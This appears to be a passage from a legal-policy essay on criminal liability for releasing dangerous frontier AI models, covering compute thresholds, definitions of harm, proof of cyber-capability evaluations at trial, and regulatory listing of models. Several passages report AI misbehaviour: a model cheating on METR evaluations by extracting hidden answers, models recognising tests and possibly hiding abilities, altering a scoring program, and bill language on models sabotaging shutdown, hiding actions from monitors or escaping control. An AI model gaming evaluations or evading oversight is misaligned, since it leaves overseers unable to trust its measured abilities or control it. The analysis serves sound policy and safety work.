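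Supporters of compute thresholds usually reply that compute is only a first filter. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but it found listing every ability that matters impractical and wanted a test that companies could easily check. A university team that uses a thousandth of M's compute can tell at once that the law doesn't apply to it. The EU also lets the Commission designate dangerous models below the threshold.

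This reply is persuasive for a deployment crime, because the prosecution must still prove separately that the model was unsafe. It also supports a low threshold, such as 10^25 operations, which would cover more developers without making a safe release criminal. The reply is much weaker for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. Under that bill, 10^25 operations is enough to make further development illegal, even if the developer could show that its model was harmless.

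## Defining "unsafe": risk, capability or missing clearance

M is above the American compute threshold, but releasing it is a crime only if it is also unsafe. A drafter can define "unsafe" by the risk a model poses, by what it can do, or by a required step that its developer has missed. In their simplest forms, the clauses might read:

- No person shall deploy a frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
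- No person shall deploy a frontier model that can break into a specified test network without human help.
- No person shall deploy a frontier model without taking part in the required government evaluation.

### How much harm counts

The risk clause depends on the meaning of "critical harm", a term from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses the equivalent term "catastrophic risk", and Morrison Foerster notes that the amended RAISE Act has the same definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose a similar definition in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

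| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Information already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it elsewhere |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No exclusion |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 50, in a single incident | More than $1 billion, in a single incident | Excluded if a source other than a foundation model has it in similar form |
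| House discussion draft, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Excluded for help with weapons |

SB 1047's definition is the least suitable for a criminal statute because jurors would have to decide how many deaths count as "mass casualties" and whether "other grave harms" were of comparable severity.

SB 53's "single incident" requirement could also complicate prosecution. Suppose criminals use M against 20 hospitals over six months, and three patients die in each attack. The 60 deaths exceed SB 53's threshold, but a prosecutor would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering a "series of cyberattacks". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also exclude losses in share value, so an attack that did $300 million of damage and took $2 billion off a company's market value would not meet their damage thresholds.

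A cyberattack counts under SB 53 only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker directed M step by step might therefore fall outside the definition, however many people died. SB 1047, by contrast, also covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack.

"Materially enabled" is the hardest phrase to apply. M has clearly enabled an attack if it writes the program that shuts down a power station, but not if it only corrects the spelling in the ransom note. It is less clear whether M has materially enabled an attack if it saves a skilled team two weeks on a six-month operation, because neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act defines "materially". An earlier version of SB 1047 had a better test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the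 test was whether the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model.

Under an extra rule in the original RAISE Act, harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. If "probable" means more likely than not, this rule would exclude nearly all rare disasters.

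The exclusions for public information are fair in principle, since nobody should go to prison because a model repeated a textbook. They are harder to apply when a model combines facts from 40 published papers into a working method, because the method may not be public even though each fact is. A statute should specify whether the facts or the method must be public for the exclusions to apply.

### Unreasonable risk

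Suppose an expert estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that M's release will lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1. A thousand deaths is far above every figure in the table, but none of these laws and bills sets a probability threshold, so jurors would have to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is unreasonable.

The expected number of deaths can't determine whether a release is unsafe, because a release with a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person also has 0.1 expected deaths, and one death is too few for any of these definitions. The estimate also needs a time period. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 each year and M stays available for five years, the total chance is about 1 in 2,000, or 0.5 expected deaths.

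Experts will also disagree widely, because such attacks are too rare to measure. If the prosecution's expert says 1 in 100 and the defence's says 1 in a million, the expected deaths range from 10 to 0.001. The jury would have to be sure that the true risk was unreasonably high. The developer has the same difficulty before release. It knows its test results and safeguards, but can only guess who will misuse M and how well the victims will defend themselves.

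The U.S. House of Representatives draft treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Licensed auditors would apply this standard, but the draft gives them no numbers. In a criminal trial, jurors might have to weigh, for example, 0.1 expected deaths against $400 million worth of programmers' time. The standard would also let a developer take bigger risks with a more profitable model.

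It would be easier to ask whether the developer left out a worthwhile precaution. If a filter costing $100,000 would have cut the chance of the attack to 1 in 100,000, it would have prevented 0.09 expected deaths, at about $1.1 million per death avoided. Most jurors would probably think it unreasonable to release M without that filter.

The best argument for a risk clause is that it covers dangers nobody thought to list. Juries already decide whether a risk was unjustifiable in reckless driving trials, but most jurors have driven a car, and they have no similar experience of releasing a frontier model. A defendant could also argue that "unreasonable risk" gives developers too little notice of what is criminal. Governor Kathy Hochul raised a related political objection to the original RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier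 AI Developers* (2026). She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", though she was criticising the bill's duties in general.

A risk clause is also hard to combine with the usual mental state requirements. If the crime requires recklessness, prosecutors must prove that a manager disregarded a substantial risk that M posed an unreasonable risk, which is a confusing test. If it requires knowledge, she can argue that she knew about the 1 in 10,000 chance but sincerely thought it reasonable. The statute should require only that she knew the facts that made the risk unreasonable.

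### A stated capability

Under a capability clause, the jury decides whether M could do a particular thing when the developer released it. This is a much clearer question, leaving aside how prosecutors would prove a test result in court. The developer can usually answer it by testing M before release.

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 similarly defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable harms such as $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The ability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. But nobody can safely test whether a model can do that much damage.

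A criminal clause should name a task that testers can run, such as M's simulated attack, and specify a time limit, a fixed set of tools and a minimum number of successes. M, which succeeded in six of ten runs, would be unsafe if the minimum were five but not if it were seven. Any minimum will be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer can see it before deciding whether to release the model.

The clause's main weakness is that it covers only the listed tasks. A model that can't break into a network might still help someone make a nerve agent. A developer could also train M to fail the listed attack while leaving it able to carry out similar ones. Officials could prevent that by keeping the details of the test secret, but then the developer could no longer check the result for itself.

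A capability clause can also cover useful models, such as those that security companies use to test networks. Its list of capabilities will go out of date as defences improve, so a legislature would have to keep amending it or let a regulator designate dangerous models.

California's legislators have twice moved away from capability definitions. SB 1047's final text no longer relied on "hazardous capability". *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that legislators folded SB 53's definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The committee lists that change among several that addressed opponents' concerns, so it is weak evidence that the capability definition was unworkable. SB 53 has large developers set and publish their own capability thresholds. A criminal statute should not use those thresholds,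 because developers could lower their risk of prosecution by setting laxer ones.

### A missing evaluation

The clearest federal example of a formal requirement is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy bill that Kwon and Casper criticised for not covering internal use. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced it on 29 September 2025. LegisLetter lists its referral to committee that day as the latest action.

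The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would cover M. Developers would have to take part in the evaluation programme and, on request, hand over materials such as training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. If M's developer had ignored the programme and given its partners access on 1 April, it would have owed at least $30 million by the end of the month.

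The bill doesn't define participation, expressly require developers to wait for test results or set a standard that a model must meet, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before release. If government testers found that M succeeded in ten attacks out of ten, they would send the developer a formal report on the risks, and the developer could lawfully release M the next day. A developer could also break the law by sending its training data two days late, even if its model were harmless.

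A jury would only have to decide whether the developer had taken part and handed over what the department requested. A developer can usually know this in advance, unless the government falls behind. The U.S. Senate bill gives the department 90 days to set up the programme, and developers can't join until it is set up, so a criminal ban should begin only when the programme is open.

A formal requirement may have little to do with safety, as New York's law shows. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, with a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement must identify the company's main owners, addresses and contacts, but need not include test results. The developer must renew it after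 any material change, so under a criminal version a company might commit an offence by failing to renew the statement after its contact person resigned.

A formal requirement is a much better basis for a crime if the step the developer skipped would have revealed the danger. A statute could prohibit release until evaluators had tested the model and found that it met a published standard. The legislature or a regulator would still have to write that standard, but the developer would know before release whether the model met it.

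### The model or its safeguards

All three clauses refer to "a frontier model", but customers usually receive a model with safeguards around it. M's filter stops all the simulated attacks, so the public API is criminal under the capability clause unless the filter counts as part of the model.

Under SB 1047, the developer's testing procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", which leaves unclear whether M's filter counts when judging its risk. The original RAISE Act was clearer. It tied the risk to the act of deploying, so the filter counts because deploying M with it creates less risk than deploying M without it.

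If the law assesses a model without its safeguards, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are equally unsafe, because they differ only in their safeguards, and a developer gets no legal credit for adding safeguards to the public version. If the law takes safeguards into account, whether a model counts as unsafe can change suddenly when someone claims to have found a bypass, as happened before the June 2026 export order.

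When a model is offered through an API, its safeguards should count, but a drafter must specify how hard testers should try to defeat them. The U.S. Senate bill requires tests that match or exceed the jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) expected in the real world, and testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. A criminal statute could also cap the testers' effort at, say, 500 hours of expert work. M would then be unsafe if five experts beat its filter in an afternoon, but not if 20 experts needed a month.

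The bypass should also have to restore the dangerous ability. Getting M to explain one software flaw doesn't show that M can complete the whole attack with its filter on. It would still be hard to judge afterwards how long a bypass would have taken to find, because bypasses often look obvious once published.

### Judging the release on the day

Suppose M's API opens on 1 May, somebody finds a bypass in July, criminals use it in September, and the trial begins two years later. The jury should judge the release as of 1 May. The bypass may show that M was already unsafe that day, but it doesn't show that any manager knew this or ignored the danger. The jury should separately judge the decision to keep the API running after July, based on what managers knew at that point.

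With hindsight, jurors will find it hard to believe that a disaster once looked unlikely. They would be partly right, because the disaster is evidence about the risk. If an expert had thought risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally plausible before the attack, the attack would make the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. But it is weak evidence of what managers could have known in May. Hindsight can also help the guilty. If nothing has gone wrong by the time of the trial, jurors may conclude that M was safe, even though a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster usually won't cause one.

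The prosecution doesn't have to prove that an attack took place, so a judge could often exclude evidence of one or tell jurors to use it only for a limited purpose. The statute could also require managers to write down their estimate of the risk and their reasons for it before release. An estimate dated 30 April may be self-serving, but prosecutors can compare it with the February test results.

Honest mistakes need some protection too. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 treated a developer that wrongly but in good faith judged its model safe as complying if it met two conditions. It had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training, and it had to stop operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. M's developer finished training on 29 January, so its deadline for reporting an error would have been 28 February, more than four months before anyone found the bypass.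 A criminal statute should instead count the 30 days from the discovery of the mistake.

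## Proving a dangerous capability at trial

If the statute makes it a crime to release a model that can complete a specified network attack, the prosecution's best evidence against M's developer is the February capability finding that M succeeded in six of ten runs. This result depends on many more choices by the people who produced it than a blood-alcohol reading does, and a defence lawyer can question each of them.

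### From a task to a score

To evaluate a model, testers choose a task, give the model tools and a computing budget, run it several times and score each run. Britain's AISI uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

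Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which is halfway, and never finished. If only complete takeovers count, Opus 4.6 scores zero, even though a skilled person might have completed the takeover from where it stopped.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

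Neither network had active defenders. In its report on the earlier version, AISI added that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones, and an expert witness should claim no more than that.

### What ten attempts can prove

Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, 3 successes in 10 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the model's true success rate. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26 to 88 percent. The intervals overlap so much that the two scores alone don't prove the newer Mythos Preview was better at this attack, though its success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was.

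Whether the margin matters depends on the wording of the crime. If the statute covers any model that "can" complete the attack, three genuine successes are nearly as strong evidence as six, because no model gets through 32 linked steps by luck. A modest success rate can also be dangerous. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Even at 7 percent, the chance is about half, though on a real network the early failures might alert somebody.

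If the statute requires a success rate of at least 50 percent, neither score is enough to prove it. A model with a true rate of 40 percent would still succeed in six or more of ten runs about one time in six, which leaves room for reasonable doubt. More attempts would help, since 120 successes in 200 would give an interval of about 53 to 67 percent. At AISI's limit, though, 200 attempts could use 20 billion tokens.

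A minimum score, such as five successes in ten runs, avoids this problem, because the jury only has to decide what happened in those runs. But a developer could repeat the test until the model failed often enough. If M's true success rate is 60 percent, it has about a one in six chance of scoring four or lower in any set of ten runs. The statute should therefore count every run.

### Disputed scores

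METR (2026) had a serious scoring problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated those attempts:

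| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

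METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for ordinary programming but less sense for a hacking test, because much of hacking is finding a way in that nobody intended. Suppose the logs show that in two of its six successes, M used an administrator's password that the testers had left on the network by mistake. M's score is 6 of 10 if those runs count as successes, 4 of 10 if they count as failures and 4 of 8 if the testers discard them.

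A sensible rule would count a run if the same trick could work against a real target. Real companies leave passwords exposed, so the two runs should probably count. A run in which M altered the scoring program to record a success should not count, although it might be evidence of a different danger. The statute or the published test has to set the rule in advance, or each side will choose the one that helps it.

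### Helping people, and hidden abilities

A high score doesn't show how much a model would help a person. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

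A prosecutor who had to prove that those models significantly helped novices would lose on this evidence, even though leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. But the study doesn't prove that the models gave no help, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could not use this result to show that a newer model is harmless. M's case is simpler because M carried out the attack itself.

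Testers can also miss an ability that a model has, which researchers call under-elicitation. AISI found that models completed more steps as their token budgets rose, and expects them to improve further beyond 100 million tokens. In a separate set of shorter tasks, it caps models at 2.5 million tokens to compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates their abilities. A developer that tested M under a similar cap might honestly report that M had failed.

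Some models also recognise tests. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test might perform below its ability. It might also attack more readily because it infers that the network is fake, but that matters little if the crime depends on what the model can do.

Both problems affect failures more than successes. If M fails, the developer might say that it lacked the skill, and the prosecution might answer that the testers didn't try hard enough. Six genuine takeovers of a network are much harder to dispute.

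### Getting the result before a jury

A judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable, for example by asking whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whose current text appears in Trial Magazine (2025), requires the side calling the expert to show that the testimony is "more likely than not" based on sufficient data and reliable methods. The opinion must also reflect "a reliable application" of those methods to the case. Some states, including New York, ask instead whether scientists in the field generally accept the method.

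The prosecution only has to show that its expert is probably reliable before the jury hears her, but the jury must be sure of guilt to convict. M's test would probably be admissible under Rule 702 if the expert could produce the logs, describe the network and explain the scoring. An error rate is harder to provide because, although experts can check whether M took over the simulated network, nobody can lawfully release M on real companies to find out how well the simulation predicts an attack.

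The rule's recent history suggests that judges should watch for exaggeration. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* describes a finding that forensic experts routinely claimed more certainty than their methods supported. The official note on the amendment, quoted in *2023 Amendment*, discourages claims of "absolute or one hundred percent certainty". An expert could tell the jury that M took over this network six times, but she should not say that M could certainly shut down a hospital.

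Another AI model may have done the scoring. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI output, but doesn't clearly apply when a party offers that output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would cover that second case, usually by requiring an expert to explain the system. The committee that Furman chairs revised the proposal in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it.

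Its future is doubtful. Speakers at an October committee meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. Prosecutors can avoid the problem by having a human expert read all ten of M's logs.

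### Cross-examining the analyst

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, including laboratory analysts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) describes how this rule developed. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used certificates stating that a substance was cocaine without calling the analysts who had signed them, and the Court held that the defendant had a right to cross-examine those analysts. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Court held that a colleague could not testify in place of the analyst who had tested a driver's blood, because the colleague could not say what the analyst had seen or expose any mistakes the analyst had made.

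In *Smith*, analyst Elizabeth Rast had left the laboratory before the trial. A substitute read her notes and gave what the state called his independent opinion that the items were illegal drugs. The Court held that his opinion depended on her notes being accurate, so the jury was hearing her statements for their truth. If a government evaluator tests M for the prosecution and then takes another job, her manager can't simply read out her results.

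The right applies only to "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those made mainly for use in a prosecution. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial, but it suggested that records made for internal review or quality control may not be. The February report on M is probably not testimonial, because the engineers tested M to find out how dangerous it was. A report would be much more likely to be testimonial if the statute required evaluators to send it to prosecutors.

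A new analyst can run M again and testify about her own results, but only if somebody has kept the right version. Retesting isn't always possible with a blood sample, which the laboratory may use up. Retesting M would also help if the original tester worked for AISI, since an American court normally can't compel a British analyst to travel.

### System cards and the exact version

Many developers release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The hearsay rule normally keeps out-of-court statements from a jury when they are offered to prove that their contents are true, but a company can't use the rule to exclude its own statements. If M's system card reports six successes in ten runs, prosecutors can use it against the developer. The company may still argue that the card was mistaken, or that a warning in it was only a precaution.

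The card is weaker evidence against an individual manager because it is the company's statement, although prosecutors could use it as her own if she approved the text. They could also use it to show what she knew when she approved the release. An email with the card attached might be enough to prove that she received it, but not that she read it.

The card must also describe the version the developer supplied, but M could have changed between the February tests and the public release. The statute should therefore require developers to preserve each released version, along with the test software, settings and logs.

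The defence also needs access to all of this. A company already has its own model's weights, but a former manager does not. Federal rules generally let defendants inspect test results and other material important to their defence. Prosecutors must also disclose evidence that favours the accused, so they would have to hand over unsuccessful runs. If evaluators ran ten sets of ten attempts and showed the jury only the best set, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would have a 38 percent chance of producing at least one set with six or more successes.

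An expert for the manager could run M in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection. A judge could also order the lawyers not to disclose the attack logs, and let the jury see details that the public record leaves out. The federal procedure for classified evidence allows summaries if they leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend herself. A summary stating only that M completed the attack would fail that test, because her expert could not check whether M had cheated.

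Secrecy also keeps the test valid. If the network's layout became public, later developers could train their models on it, and a high score would no longer show that a model could attack an unfamiliar network.

### Would developers stop testing?

A developer's lawyer might reasonably advise it to test less if prosecutors can use every result. Without the February tests, prosecutors would have much less evidence that M was dangerous, and hardly any that the developer's managers knew. The incentive to test less is strongest when the crime requires knowledge or recklessness, since ignorance then helps the defence. American evidence law addresses a similar concern in Rule 407, which generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs.

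The law could require developers to test their models and produce the results, even incriminating ones, because a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. It would also have to set a minimum budget and number of runs, since a developer could otherwise comply by giving the model a tiny budget and stopping after two attempts. Managers who knowingly rig the test would have to face punishment.

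Outside evaluators would be less tempted than the developer to test badly, but they depend heavily on its cooperation. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, access to the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents, which METR treated as a good sign. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions. It acknowledged, however, that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

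If evaluators might testify for the prosecution, developers would probably share less with them voluntarily. A criminal statute would therefore have to give evaluators a right of access and forbid contracts that stop them from reporting a dangerous result.

Limited immunity is the best answer for tests that the law doesn't require. It should protect a developer that finds a danger, reports it promptly and withholds or withdraws the model. Suppose new tests in July reveal that M can also attack power stations, and the developer reports this and closes the API within three days. Prosecutors should not be able to use those results to prove that M had been unsafe since May. The immunity should end if the developer leaves the API open or publishes the weights. It should not cover the February results, because the managers knew them and still released M.

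Immunity would not remove the disincentive completely, because a company might still worry that reporting a danger would lead to civil claims or bad publicity. But it would give a developer a good reason to keep looking for dangers after release, when customers may already be using the model.

### M's result in court

At the trial of M's developer, the dispute over the two password runs could decide the case under one version of the clause and make no difference under the others:

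| What the prosecution must prove | Both runs are successes (6 of 10) | Both are failures (4 of 10) | The testers discard both (4 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M succeeded in at least five of ten runs | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| M can complete the attack | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| M's true success rate is at least 50 percent | Not proved; 26 to 88 percent | Not proved; 12 to 74 percent | Not proved; 16 to 84 percent |

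Defining a dangerous capability as something a model "can" do makes conviction easiest, but it would also cover a model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts. Requiring a minimum score is fairer to developers, as long as the statute specifies how to treat disputed runs.

The charge also has to match the test. With its filter on, M completed none of ten simulated attacks. Its true success rate could still be up to about 31 percent, so the result doesn't prove that the public API was safe. But the developer doesn't have to prove that, and the prosecution would need evidence that someone could get past the filter.

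The case is stronger for the weights published on 1 August, which anyone can run without the filter. The prosecution's expert could download the file, confirm it is the February model, and repeat the test as many times as the clause requires. She could then testify about her own runs, and a defence expert could repeat them on the same file.

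## Letting a regulator designate dangerous models

Prosecutors in a cocaine trial don't have to prove that cocaine is dangerous, because it is already on an official list. The jury decides only whether the powder was cocaine and what the defendant knew about it. A deployment crime could work the same way. If a regulator had listed model M before 1 August, prosecutors would have to prove that the file the developer published was M. They could prove this with a checksum, and the trial would no longer depend on simulated attacks or disputed passwords.

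### How officials list a drug

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs, such as heroin, that have a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Schedule II drugs, such as cocaine and fentanyl, also have a high potential for abuse but have a medical use. The other three schedules cover progressively less harmful drugs, down to some cough medicines with a little codeine.

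Congress wrote the original lists, and the Attorney General can add to them, in practice through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA collects evidence, then asks the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Act lists eight factors to consider. Three are the drug's potential for abuse, the history and current pattern of abuse, and the scope, duration and significance of abuse. The others are the drug's pharmacological effect, the state of scientific knowledge about it, the risk to public health, the danger of dependence, and whether the drug is an immediate precursor of one already listed.

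The DEA must accept the health department's scientific and medical findings, and it can't list a drug if the department recommends against controlling it. Otherwise, the DEA publishes a proposed rule, and people with an interest in it can comment and ask for a hearing. They have 30 days to challenge the final rule in a federal appeals court.

The U.S. Supreme Court has said that adding a drug to the federal schedules of controlled substances typically takes 6 to 12 months, but a dispute can make it take much longer. The DEA proposed putting MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I in July 1984 and issued a final rule in late 1986. A federal appeals court set that rule aside in 1987 because the DEA had treated the lack of federal marketing approval as conclusive proof that MDMA had no accepted medical use. The DEA put MDMA back in Schedule I in March 1988.

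### Emergency scheduling

Drug makers exploited the delay by slightly altering a listed drug and selling the new version until officials listed that too. So in 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily put a drug in Schedule I when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Officials need to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. They must give at least 30 days' notice and consider any comments from the health department, but they don't need its recommendation or a hearing. A temporary listing now lasts two years and can be extended for a third.

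In 2011 the DEA took 43 days to go from notice to order for three stimulants sold as "bath salts". It had earlier taken 97 days for five synthetic cannabinoids.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a stimulant known as Euphoria in a home laboratory while it was temporarily listed. They argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its power to define crimes to the Attorney General. The Court didn't decide whether Congress must give more specific guidance when officials will be defining crimes, because it found this statute specific enough either way, citing the "imminent hazard" standard, the three factors and the notice requirement. It also allowed the Attorney General to delegate the power to the DEA.

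Under the statute, temporary orders were "not subject to judicial review". The Court read this as barring lawsuits before enforcement, but said a defendant could still challenge the order at a criminal trial. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote separately that he considered the chance to make that challenge essential to the result.

### Altered drugs and altered models

In 1986 Congress added another rule for altered drugs, which it called analogues. An analogue has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug, and it either has a substantially similar or greater effect or is claimed or intended by the seller to have one. If the seller intends people to consume it, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug even though no official has listed it.

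A seller might not know which substances count. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), Stephen McFadden had supplied a video shop with bath salts labelled as not for human consumption. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew its structure and effects, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. The Court sent the case back because the jury instructions had not fully required this.

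Chief Justice Roberts doubted the second method. Someone who knows that a powder is heroin almost certainly knows it is illegal, but someone who knows the identity of an obscure chemical may not. Most models on a new list would be more like the obscure chemical.

An AI statute could define an analogue similarly, as a model derived from a listed one that performs about as well on the dangerous task. The stranger who spent $5,000 removing M's refusals would probably be guilty under either of *McFadden*'s methods once M was on the list. A student who shrank M to run on a laptop, and never tested it on networks, might know neither that M was on the list nor what it could do, in which case she should be acquitted.

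### What goes on the list

A regulator could list an exact file, a named model or a class of models. A match with an exact file is the easiest to prove, but anyone could escape the listing by changing a single weight, which would change the file's checksum.

Naming M avoids that problem but raises the question of which later versions are still M. The emergency power in the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has the most complete answer so far. Unless it says otherwise, an order under that power also covers any model made by modifying the listed model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it, storing it at lower precision or merging it with another model. The order covers distilled copies too, if the training happened after the order and relied in substantial part on the listed model's outputs.

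These rules depend only on where a model came from. If M's developer retrained M so thoroughly that it failed at every simulated attack, the order would still cover the harmless version until the Secretary of Commerce rescinded it. A criminal statute should also require some evidence that the new version is dangerous, as the analogue law does with its test of effect.

A class listing would name an ability, such as taking over a specified test network in at least five of ten runs. It would cover M's competitors as well as M, so officials would not have to list each new release separately. The DEA did something similar in 2018, when it temporarily listed all "fentanyl-related substances" by describing their structure. Congress made that listing permanent in 2025. But a chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to the class, while an engineer has to run a model to find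 out, so the jury would again be arguing about how to score the ten runs.

It would be better to use the class to decide who must report to the regulator, and to base the crime on a named model and its dangerous derivatives.

### Five designs compared

Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities", and M would qualify automatically because of its training compute. The European Commission can already designate models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII gives seven criteria: parameters, training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks, reach among businesses and number of users.

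Some of these criteria measure influence more than danger. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union, and a popular translation model could have that many. Reliance on such criteria is acceptable for designation, which only adds regulatory duties, but they would be a poor reason to make supplying the model a crime. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months.

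The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a criminal version of this approach. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply to a single channel of access or depend on specified safeguards, so the Secretary could leave M's filtered API running but prohibit publication of the weights. The order would also have to include the conditions for lifting it. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs someone else to, would face up to 10 years in prison.

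The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after a "covered incident" occurs outside structured testing. These incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, escaping control, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend. M's February results would therefore never be enough for a shutdown order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that even the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test. The bill has no criminal penalty, but a company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day.

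In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The judge could grant the request only if there was an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. If that list is complete, the bill leaves out chemical weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

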